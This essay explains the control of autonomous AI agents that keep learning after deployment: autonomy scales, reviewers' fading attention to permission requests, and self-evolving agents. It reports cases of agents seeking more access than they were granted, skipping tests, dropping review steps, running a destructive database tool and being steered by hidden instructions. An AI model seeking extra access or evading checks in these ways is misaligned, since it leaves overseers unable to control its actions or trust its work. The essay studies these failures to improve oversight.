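# Fully autonomous AI systems that keep adapting after deployment, and the problem of controlling them

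## Agents, frozen models and models that keep learning

A fully autonomous AI system that keeps adapting after deployment plans and carries out actions without waiting for anyone's approval, and its behaviour keeps changing because it learns from what it does. Each of these traits already exists on its own. AI agents write and run code with nobody checking every step, and some prediction software keeps learning from fresh data for years. A system with both traits is a problem to control because it acts before the people responsible for it can check what it is doing, and it may no longer behave as it did when they tested it.

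### How a language model gets its behaviour

Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network that passes text, in the form of numbers, through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which are set during training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes.

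One such adjustment is a gradient step. The training program measures the model's error on some data, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error and how steeply, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight, which it multiplies by its input. If the weight is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the model outputs 6 and its squared error is 9. The slope of the error is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises from 2 to 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. Training a language model means doing this to billions of weights at once, many times over. The formula uses only the data at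 hand, so it doesn't protect what the model did well before unless the developer adds a term for that purpose.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by fine-tuning it on example answers or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they do not want.

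Safety training uses the same tools. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, or reward the model for refusing, and the gradient steps make refusal more likely than compliance. They can then measure the model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. This tendency to refuse is spread across the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a later gradient step taken for another purpose can change it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the safe settings of the weights as a basin that a model learning one task after another must stay inside throughout, not just at the end. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers also layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring to limit the damage when one fails.

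### From model to agent

By itself, a language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that supplies tools, a memory and a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of the tools it may use, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, and the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next action, and the loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. An agent repairing a broken program might run the program's tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again, dozens of times, without its user's involvement.

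All of this works with a frozen model, one whose weights stay the same while people use it. But if the agent stores notes during one task and reads them in the next, it may act differently in June than it did in January, even with identical weights. A frozen model therefore does not guarantee that the whole system stays the same. Post-deployment adaptation is the broader term for any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from its own use, whether the change is in weights, memory, tools or workflow.

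### Two orders of work

Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing a model until the results satisfy them, then freeze its weights and release it. Afterwards they collect feedback, fine-tune the model again and release a new version, but each version is fixed, so they can test it before anyone depends on it. Safety training follows the same pattern. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that the traditional method assumes a single pass over a fixed set of human preferences, and that a later correction means running the whole procedure again.

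Developers also have a technical reason to freeze models. A network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This is why current language models are largely static, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

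In continual learning, a system keeps learning during use and aims to retain its earlier knowledge. After the developer trains and deploys it, the system repeatedly gathers experience, updates and acts. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a small working example using NeuralOS, a model that imitates a computer's operating system by predicting the next screen image from the user's clicks and keystrokes. The researchers first trained it for two months on synthetic data. After releasing it, they collected 746 sequences of real use over 14 days, containing about 88,000 transitions from one screen to the next. They fed this data into a continuous fine-tuning process and kept uploading the new weights to the live model. NeuralOS improved markedly, but people who tried it at different points in the run were using different models under the same name.

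That did no harm in a program that draws screens. But when a model has safety training, the timing of tests matters a good deal, and such a cycle no longer has an obvious point for them. A keynote at the 2025 Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, pointed out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume one static base model. According to Goemans and colleagues, a previously safe model could go wrong if malicious users fed it poisoned data or if it accidentally unlearned its safety training. Drift is the growing gap between how a system behaved when its developers tested it and how it behaves now.

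### Autonomy and adaptation in four combinations

Autonomy and adaptation are separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other.

| | Behaviour stays fixed after release | Behaviour keeps changing through use |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides what happens** | *Frozen chatbot.* It suggests a recipe, and the cook decides whether to follow it. | *Supervised learner.* It forecasts machine failures, learns from each new product line, and leaves the repair decision to maintenance staff. |
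| **The system acts without approval** | *Frozen agent acting alone.* It repairs software overnight, with the same weights every night and no notes from earlier jobs. | *Autonomous learner.* It buys a household's groceries and revises its own buying habits from the results. |

Both properties really come in degrees, and autonomy in particular has several recognised grades, but the corners show the problem most clearly.

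The best argument for letting systems learn in use comes from models that people supervise. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. A model for this task has to learn each new configuration without forgetting the old ones still in production, and the machines generate too much data for the company to store it all and retrain from scratch. The continual methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Because the forecasts support a decision that a person makes, an engineer who knows the machine has a chance to disregard them if an update makes them worse.

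A frozen agent has no engineer working alongside it, but its model stays the same after testing. If it deletes the wrong file, its developers can put it back in that situation, look for the fault and correct every copy. Their tests may have missed the problem, as tests often do, but the results still apply to the model that is running.

An autonomous learner has neither protection. Suppose the grocery agent learns to minimize how many of its orders the household cancels. By trial and error, it finds that orders placed minutes before the shop's cancellation deadline nearly always go through, so it starts ordering late. Tests before release could not have caught this habit because the agent had not yet learned it, and no one reviews the orders because the household got the agent to avoid that chore. The family may notice only when they see the bill, or not at all. Meanwhile, the agent keeps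 learning from late orders that nobody cancelled, so each round of learning strengthens the habit.

This last effect arises only when a system both acts autonomously and keeps learning. A frozen agent can repeat a mistake indefinitely, but the mistake cannot change the model. When a person supervises a model that keeps learning, they can catch a mistake before it has consequences that the model then learns from. An autonomous learner's actions help determine what it learns from next, so an error can pass into the next version of the system before anyone has seen it.

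The position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues against keeping agents frozen. It grants that developers can exhaustively test a fixed policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions, and catalogue its failures. But the world around the policy changes, so the policy either gets worse in ways that may be unsafe or needs people to step in, which has its own risks. A continual learner might also absorb new safety rules without a complete retraining. The point about decay is a strong argument against leaving a model frozen for years, but a much weaker one against freezing it between tests and releasing updates in batches, which is roughly what developers of language models do now. The drawback of batch updates is that an agent doesn't learn from a failure until the next release, which makes it less useful in the meantime.

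### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry is older than almost all of the technology. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1951 to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Unlike Butler and Turing, Wiener used a machine that learned as his example.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, discussed IBM's draughts-playing (checkers) programs. He distinguished machines with a rigid policy from a newer kind whose policy improves with experience. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, he reported, the learning kind could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, and such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". His argument rests on speed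 and information, and does not assume that the machine wants anything. To correct a machine, people must notice and understand a problem in time, and a machine may work through its data so fast that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

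Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the draughts program, disagreed in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either ones the programmer specified in advance or ones derived from those by rules the programmer also specified.

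Samuel's own program shows both what he meant and where his reply falls short. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program scored each position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a coefficient, and learned by adjusting the coefficients. It needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine play to outplay its author. But it could not learn whether having more pieces than the opponent was good or bad, so Samuel had to fix the sign of that term himself. With the sign reversed, he noted, the program would play to give its pieces away, and learning would only make it better at doing so. The aim did come from the programmer, as Samuel insisted, but a machine that grows more skilled at pursuing a wrong aim is very close to what Wiener feared.

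Learning after release weakens Samuel's position further. The programmer still specifies the rule by which the system updates, but nobody specifies in advance the experience it learns from, which comes from users and from the system's own actions.

Samuel (1962) held to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later view of automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears largely unjustified. He also conceded that computers had gained speed and complexity in ways Wiener could not have foreseen, and supposed that seeing them would have made Wiener more afraid.

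## What separates full autonomy from supervised operation

Wiener worried about machines that work too fast for people to correct them in time. Whether people can correct an agent in time depends on how it is supervised as well as on the agent itself. In supervised operation, a person must approve what the system does, or can in practice review it and stop it. A fully autonomous system can act without anyone's approval. Most agents in use fall somewhere in between, and researchers have graded them in two ways, by the person's role and by the program's code.

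### Grading by the person's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its example is an agent that researches and writes a report. Paying a company's invoices is a harder case, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse. Suppose a clerk uses an agent that can read invoices, compare them with purchase orders and send money.

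| The clerk's role | What she sees | What she decides | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every invoice, with the agent's suggestions beside it | Which invoices to handle, whether they are correct and when to pay | Everything, until she sends the payment herself |
| Collaborator | A shared list showing her work and the agent's | Who handles which invoices, and when to take one over | Any entry the agent made, by editing it before the money goes |
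| Consultant | The agent's plan, its progress and its questions | Matters of judgement, such as which supplier to pay first | Unpaid work, by pausing the agent and asking it to redo a step |
| Approver | Only what the agent brings to her, such as payments above 5,000 euros | Yes or no | Payments she refuses; smaller ones have already gone |
| Observer | A log of activity | Whether to switch the agent off | Nothing already paid; the switch only prevents further payments |

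The clerk loses the most control when she moves from consultant to approver. As a consultant, she still influences how the agent works through the pile, but as an approver, she sees only the cases that a rule flags for approval. If the rule flags only invoices above 5,000 euros, for example, she never sees a fraudster's invoices for 4,900 euros. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. As an observer, the clerk supervises the agent only if she can read the log and stop the agent before it pays.

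### Grading by the program's code

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues from the AI company Hugging Face, grades agents by how much control the model has over the steps a program takes.

At the lowest level, called a simple processor, the model reads a scanned invoice and displays the supplier and the amount. Nothing else in the program depends on its output. A clerk checks the figures, corrects any misread digits and makes the payment herself. At the next level, a router chooses between paths that developers wrote, perhaps by labelling each invoice routine or disputed. The clerk decides the disputed ones, and can retrieve a mislabelled invoice if the routine path hasn't paid it yet. In a tool call, the model picks a function and fills in the details, such as a transfer of 840 euros to a named supplier on Friday. The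 clerk can find the transfer in the schedule and cancel it before then, and the developers can build a limit on the amount into the function.

A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. It looks up the order, emails the supplier about a discrepancy, pays, and opens the next invoice. The clerk sees a chain of actions, and if an early one was wrong, she has to undo whatever followed from it. But every action comes from a list the developers wrote.

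A fully autonomous agent, as Mitchell and colleagues use the term, writes and runs new code, so it is not limited to a fixed list of actions. If no tool can read a supplier's file format, it writes a converter. If the bank's web form is slow, it might write a script that submits payments in bulk. The clerk may see the script or only its results, and reversing the payments could mean tracing hundreds of transfers that nobody had planned for.

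The two scales can rate the same system differently. A router that runs every night with nobody watching is near the bottom of Mitchell's scale, even though its user is only an observer. A coding agent that asks before running each program it writes is at the top of Mitchell's scale, but its user is an approver. Full autonomy depends only on whether anyone has to give approval, so even a simple payment program can be fully autonomous. An agent at the top of both scales is harder to control because nobody could have listed in advance what to watch for.

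### Ability and permission

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because an agent good enough to work alone may still have to ask for approval, while a poor one may run unattended. To find out how much help an agent needs, they propose giving it a set of tasks alone, then with a person who only approves, then with one who also advises, until it reaches a required success rate. The agent's owner must still decide how much it may do without supervision.

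Users seem to give AI agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. The evaluation group METR had estimated that one of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet in autumn 2025, only one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. The figures are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long the agent worked. But the threshold rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were allowing the agent more latitude as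 well as getting better models.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that companies grant an agent autonomy one skill at a time, based on evidence. The agent first observes, then drafts in isolation, then proposes outputs for approval, and finally acts alone. Each promotion after the first requires a rate of human corrections that is falling and below a set ceiling, as well as explicit human authorisation. Demotion is automatic. Under this scheme, the invoice agent could be allowed to match invoices to orders by itself long before it is allowed to make payments.

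Weber and Taneja point out a weakness in their own rule, which is that reviewers correct less when an agent improves and also when they stop checking carefully. In effect:

correction rate = agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

If an agent gets 10 per cent of invoices wrong and a clerk reviewing its work catches nine errors in ten, she corrects 9 per cent of the invoices. If her attention slips and she catches only two in ten, she corrects 2 per cent. The agent then looks ready for more autonomy, although it makes as many mistakes as before. Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors from time to time to measure the reviewer as well as the agent. Their trial was a small pilot that used an AI judge, so it doesn't show whether this works with tired human reviewers.

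### How much a reviewer can check

Even a fully attentive reviewer runs out of time:

share reviewed = 3,600 ÷ (actions per hour × seconds per review)

Suppose the invoice system takes 2,000 actions an hour, counting every file it opens and every message it sends, and the clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one. She can check 120 an hour, or 6 per cent of them. To check every action, the company would need 17 clerks working without a break, or one who spends 1.8 seconds on each.

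Checking a random 6 per cent of actions helps catch recurring errors. If 50 of the 2,000 actions contain the same error, the clerk has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. She has a 6 per cent chance of finding a single wrong transfer, and the money may be gone by the time she does.

One remedy is to send the clerk only the actions that matter. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the clerk would have 16 actions an hour to check, which would take eight minutes, though a payments agent would surely take more irreversible actions than that. The saving also depends on sorting the actions correctly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a sorter that used a language model to classify tools from their descriptions.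 In a simulation where a user banned a whole category of action, such as deleting things, the sorter still let through 14 per cent of the tools in that category.

### What people do when an agent asks

The arithmetic depends on reviewers checking each action. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve every action still approved 40 per cent of this overreach, and spent about 142 seconds on the whole day, or 8 seconds per action. They may have welcomed some of the overreach, as 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they approved 32 per cent. The participants also had no real messages or money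 at stake.

Another group in the same experiment could write rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant brought to them. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control.

Even professionals may approve most of the dangerous commands an agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about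 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, which may have made them careless, but that was true throughout each session, so it does not easily explain why the refusal rate fell.

Developers report much the same habits in surveys. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about checking an agent's code and, separately, about checking its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code,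 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review may miss what an agent did, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more without looking, and only 20 per cent of the sample logged or audited what their agents did.

Experienced users do supervise in other ways. Anthropic's earlier study found that newcomers to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. But users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, or because the agent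 was slow or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons are steering the work, and may still miss a dangerous command that looks routine.

Human involvement is also less common on harder tasks. Anthropic found signs of it in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. The overall figure was 73 per cent, which the company treats as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

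### Why people trust too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in automation back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the people who now supervise it lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. In the paper's experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error. The instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, and some of the errors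 passed them. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors that did. In 79 per cent of the failures with a valid rating, they were highly confident that their solution met every requirement.

Time spent on a task distinguished success from failure much better than confidence did. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also paused more between keystrokes when they succeeded, so steady typing is not necessarily a sign of careful review. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

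A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors on the task immediately after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest a problem with supervising an agent that is nearly always right, because its reviewer gets few reminders to check its work.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

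Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. Their case rests on these premises:

1. Each step up the scale moves control from people to the system.
2. The models inside agents make errors and behave inconsistently, and errors compound over many steps.
3. Human-made safeguards cover what people foresaw, while a system that writes its own code can act outside them.
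4. People who keep some control can catch errors that machines miss.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks.

The first premise follows from the scale's design. The second is well supported, and errors add up quickly. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Real agents correct some of their own errors, so this figure overstates the danger for tasks where mistakes are easy to see.

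Mitchell and colleagues argue that at the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code, however, may find a route that nobody thought to block. As evidence for the value of human judgement, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

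A qualitative review of research, products and marketing examined how 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, fare as autonomy rises. It found growing risks for privacy, safety and security, and a mix of risks and benefits for efficiency and assistance. Because the review was qualitative, it identifies what can go wrong but does not estimate how often.

The paper's conclusion is also unclear about which systems it rules out. Its table counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include the ordinary coding agents that many developers now use every day. Elsewhere the paper specifies code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent confined to a sealed test environment. This narrower definition is easier to defend, but its usefulness depends on whether the constraints hold.

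### Benefits, access and the failure of approval

Defenders of autonomy can argue that it has real benefits. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though better models may account for both changes. Feng and colleagues add that a person can make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to follow, and that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where actions have no outside effects.

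This undermines the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but most of the gain comes from not having to approve every step, which doesn't require removing the person's ability to intervene. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and says that oversight should focus on whether they can monitor effectively and step in. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people should keep some control over a future artificial intelligence that matches human general ability, even if it helped with climate change or hunger.

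Another reply is that risk depends on access as much as on autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator. It can waste electricity and get sums wrong, but it can't empty a bank account. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, the agent can drain its user's account only because somebody connected it to the account. The invoice agent would be far safer if it could prepare payments but lacked the credentials to send them, whatever the clerk clicked.

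I would be a mistake, though, to treat access as fixed while autonomy grows.

An agent that can write and run code can also seek more access. In one case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's automated check blocked the attempt. Access and autonomy therefore need to be limited together, and the agent must not be able to change the limits on access.

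The most damaging reply is that human approval, which Mitchell and colleagues count on to catch errors, may miss most of them. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent. If 2 of the invoice system's 2,000 hourly actions were dangerous, then at those rates people would let through about 1.7 an hour, and the automated check would let through about one every four and a half hours.

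Commenting on the study, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but stressed the 11 per cent that it missed. He was more worried about hidden instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a command in a set-up guide to install a malicious package. He concluded that an agent should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone tricked it. If only another program checks a system's actions, the system is not under human supervision. It may be safer than a system with an inattentive human approver, but it is closer to full autonomy.

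Careless approval is therefore a reason to redesign supervision rather than abandon it. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people do exercise judgement when the question is large enough. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents that have broad access and can take irreversible actions, because a person who sees a few important decisions could prevent real harm. It is weak for agents in closed environments, and it does not justify approval requests that nobody reads.

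Careless approval does more harm when the system learns from it. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If the invoice agent takes each of the clerk's clicks as a sign that it acted correctly, approvals she gives while tired one afternoon can make it less likely to ask her about large transfers the next day.

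## How a deployed system changes itself

The clerk's tired clicks can change the invoice agent only if something carries them from one task into the next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe how this works in a self-evolving agent, one that improves its own weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience. They write the agent as a list of the parts that can change:

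θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

The workflow is the order in which the system does things, including who or what checks the work. The agent performs a task and leaves a record, τ, of every situation it met and every action it took. It then receives feedback, r, either from outside, such as a passed test or a user's approval, or from its own assessment of its work. An update function, f, turns these into a new version of the agent:

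θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The next task starts from θ′ and produces its own record and feedback, so after two tasks the agent is f(f(θ₀, τ₀, r₀), τ₁, r₁). The developers tested θ₀, but they can't compute the later versions in advance because the records and feedback come from jobs that nobody has assigned yet. Two copies of the agent in different offices will therefore diverge.

Designers choose f to maximise total usefulness across many tasks, and usefulness typically means performance. If an agent completes more tasks by checking less, that counts as an improvement unless the designer has included checking in the measure.

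### One coding agent, four kinds of change

Suppose a theatre has a coding agent that maintains its ticket website. On Monday, while the agent is repairing the seating plan, the payment tests fail because the bank's test server is down, and a developer tells the agent to carry on without them. The agent adds a line to its notes: "Payment tests fail for outside reasons, skip them." On Tuesday the scaffolding puts those notes at the start of the model's input, and the agent skips the payment tests again, although the server is now working. The note was true when the agent wrote it, and it has changed the agent's behavior without any change to the model's weights.

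A developer can undo this by deleting the line. Anthropic's memory service for developers stores memories as files and logs which agent and session each one came from. Developers can also restore an earlier version or remove content from the history. Correcting the memory does not repair the code that the agent released on Tuesday without testing it.

Other memory systems keep records of whole tasks and retrieve the ones that resemble the new task. What the agent learns from these records is harder to find, because it isn't written down. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds that customers never asked for. A developer could read every record and find nothing false. To undo the habit, someone would have to notice the pattern across the records and remove or rebalance the ones that caused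 it.

The theatre's agent needs an empty database for testing, so it writes a script that clears one and saves it as a tool described as "resets the database". Two weeks later, while investigating slow bookings, it finds the tool and runs it on the live database, erasing the bookings. The script works as it did before, but nobody had checked whether it was safe to run there. Agents can also take in tools from public code repositories, where useful-looking code may contain a malicious part. Deleting a bad tool prevents further use, provided that no other agent has copied it, but recovering the bookings requires a backup.

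The workflow can change too. AFlow, one of the systems Shao and colleagues tested, writes the workflow as a program, tries out variants, and continues the search from those that score well. Imagine that the theatre uses a similar optimiser whose score also penalises running time, and that a second model reviews each of the agent's edits. If the review rarely catches anything on the practice tasks, a variant without it scores higher and the optimiser adopts it. The developers can restore the old workflow in a minute, but the next search will probably drop the review again, because the scoring hasn't changed. The same problem affects every component, since restoring an earlier θ, for example, leaves in place the f and r that produced the bad version.

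At the end of the month, the agent's supplier retrains the model on sessions in which developers accepted the code. Sessions without payment tests finished sooner, and developers accepted most of them, so retraining makes the model more likely to skip tests. The agent now skips slow tests even in projects that never had a note like the theatre's, and deleting that note doesn't stop it. The supplier can reload an earlier copy of the weights, but this also removes everything useful the model has learned since. It can instead train the model to stop skipping tests, though this might disrupt other behavior.

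Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a click becomes a change in weights. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

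0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion pays only when the user is more than 25 per cent likely to accept it. Training then makes well-rewarded choices more probable. For a single choice, the step is roughly:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × reward × slope of the choice's log-probability

The slope for a weight measures how much a slight increase in that weight would raise the log probability of what the model just did. The user's opinion enters the calculation only through the reward, which is the same whether the user read the suggestion carefully or pressed the key out of habit.

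### Bounded and legible change

The theatre's developers could remove the note in seconds, while the same habit in the weights was hard even to locate. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn in use, draws two distinctions that help explain why. Change is bounded if something limits how far the system can move from the version its developers tested, and unbounded otherwise. It is legible if people can read what the system has learned, and opaque otherwise. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

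People can usually read the notes that a system adds on top of a frozen model, and deleting all of them restores the system that the developers tested. Some products also limit the notes' size. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes at the start of each session. But limiting the amount of text only loosely limits behaviour, because even a note as short as "skip the payment tests" can change what the system does in important ways.

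Repeated retraining of all the weights can change a model without limit unless someone keeps comparing the result with the original, tested model. Suppose each update may change at most 1 per cent of the model's answers on a fixed set of questions. After 50 updates, as many as half the answers could differ from the original's. A developer who compared each version only with the one before it would never see more than 1 per cent of the answers change.

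A developer who reads an agent's notes learns what it saved, but not necessarily what it will do. Anthropic says that Claude treats instruction files and its own notes as context, with no guarantee that it will follow them, and that it may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, users need a separate program that runs before the action. If an agent saves a thousand notes, few people will read them all.

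A developer can list every weight that changed and still not know what the change means. Small add-on layers trained on top of a frozen model can't be read either, but a developer can detach them to recover the original model.

### Why most released models stay frozen

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new learning, follows from the way gradient steps work. A toy model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate this. The model multiplies each weight by its own input and adds the results. On an old task the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2, so a = 1 and b = 1 is a perfect solution. On a new task the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3, but the model outputs 1. Training on the new task raises a to 3 but leaves b at 1, because b's input is 0 and so b doesn't affect the error. The model now gets the new task right, but on the old task it outputs 3 +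 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The model could have learned both tasks, since a = 3 and b = −1 solves them together, but nothing in the new data pushes b towards −1. If the developer mixes examples of the old task into the training, the gradient steps do lead to those values. This is called rehearsal, and it is a standard remedy. It requires keeping old data and training on it again, which takes a lot of storage and computation for a model that has learned from much of the internet.

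Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. The article contrasts these models with the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately while the neocortex changes slowly. Most language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus. They can also lose their safety training, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

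Developers can now control forgetting fairly well when they plan the training. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) retrained all the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and journalistic work at Thomson Reuters. They report that they almost completely eliminated forgetting, and the model's average score over a wide range of tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Some abilities still declined; coding, for example, fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The team had months to choose the data, adjust the mixture and test the result. A model that learns from whatever its users do has none of those advantages, so *Thomson* is better evidence for frequent planned updates than for live learning.

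Developers also freeze models because some users would deliberately teach them bad behavior. In a well-known early case, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of those messages only repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests. It did show how quickly strangers will exploit a system that adapts to them in public. Transformer makes the same point about current models and adds that, with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably erase some of the original training.

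Cost is another obstacle to live learning. A company can serve many people at once on the same hardware because they all share one set of weights. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, notes that giving each user separate weights would prevent this, which makes live learning an awkward fit for mass-market chatbots.

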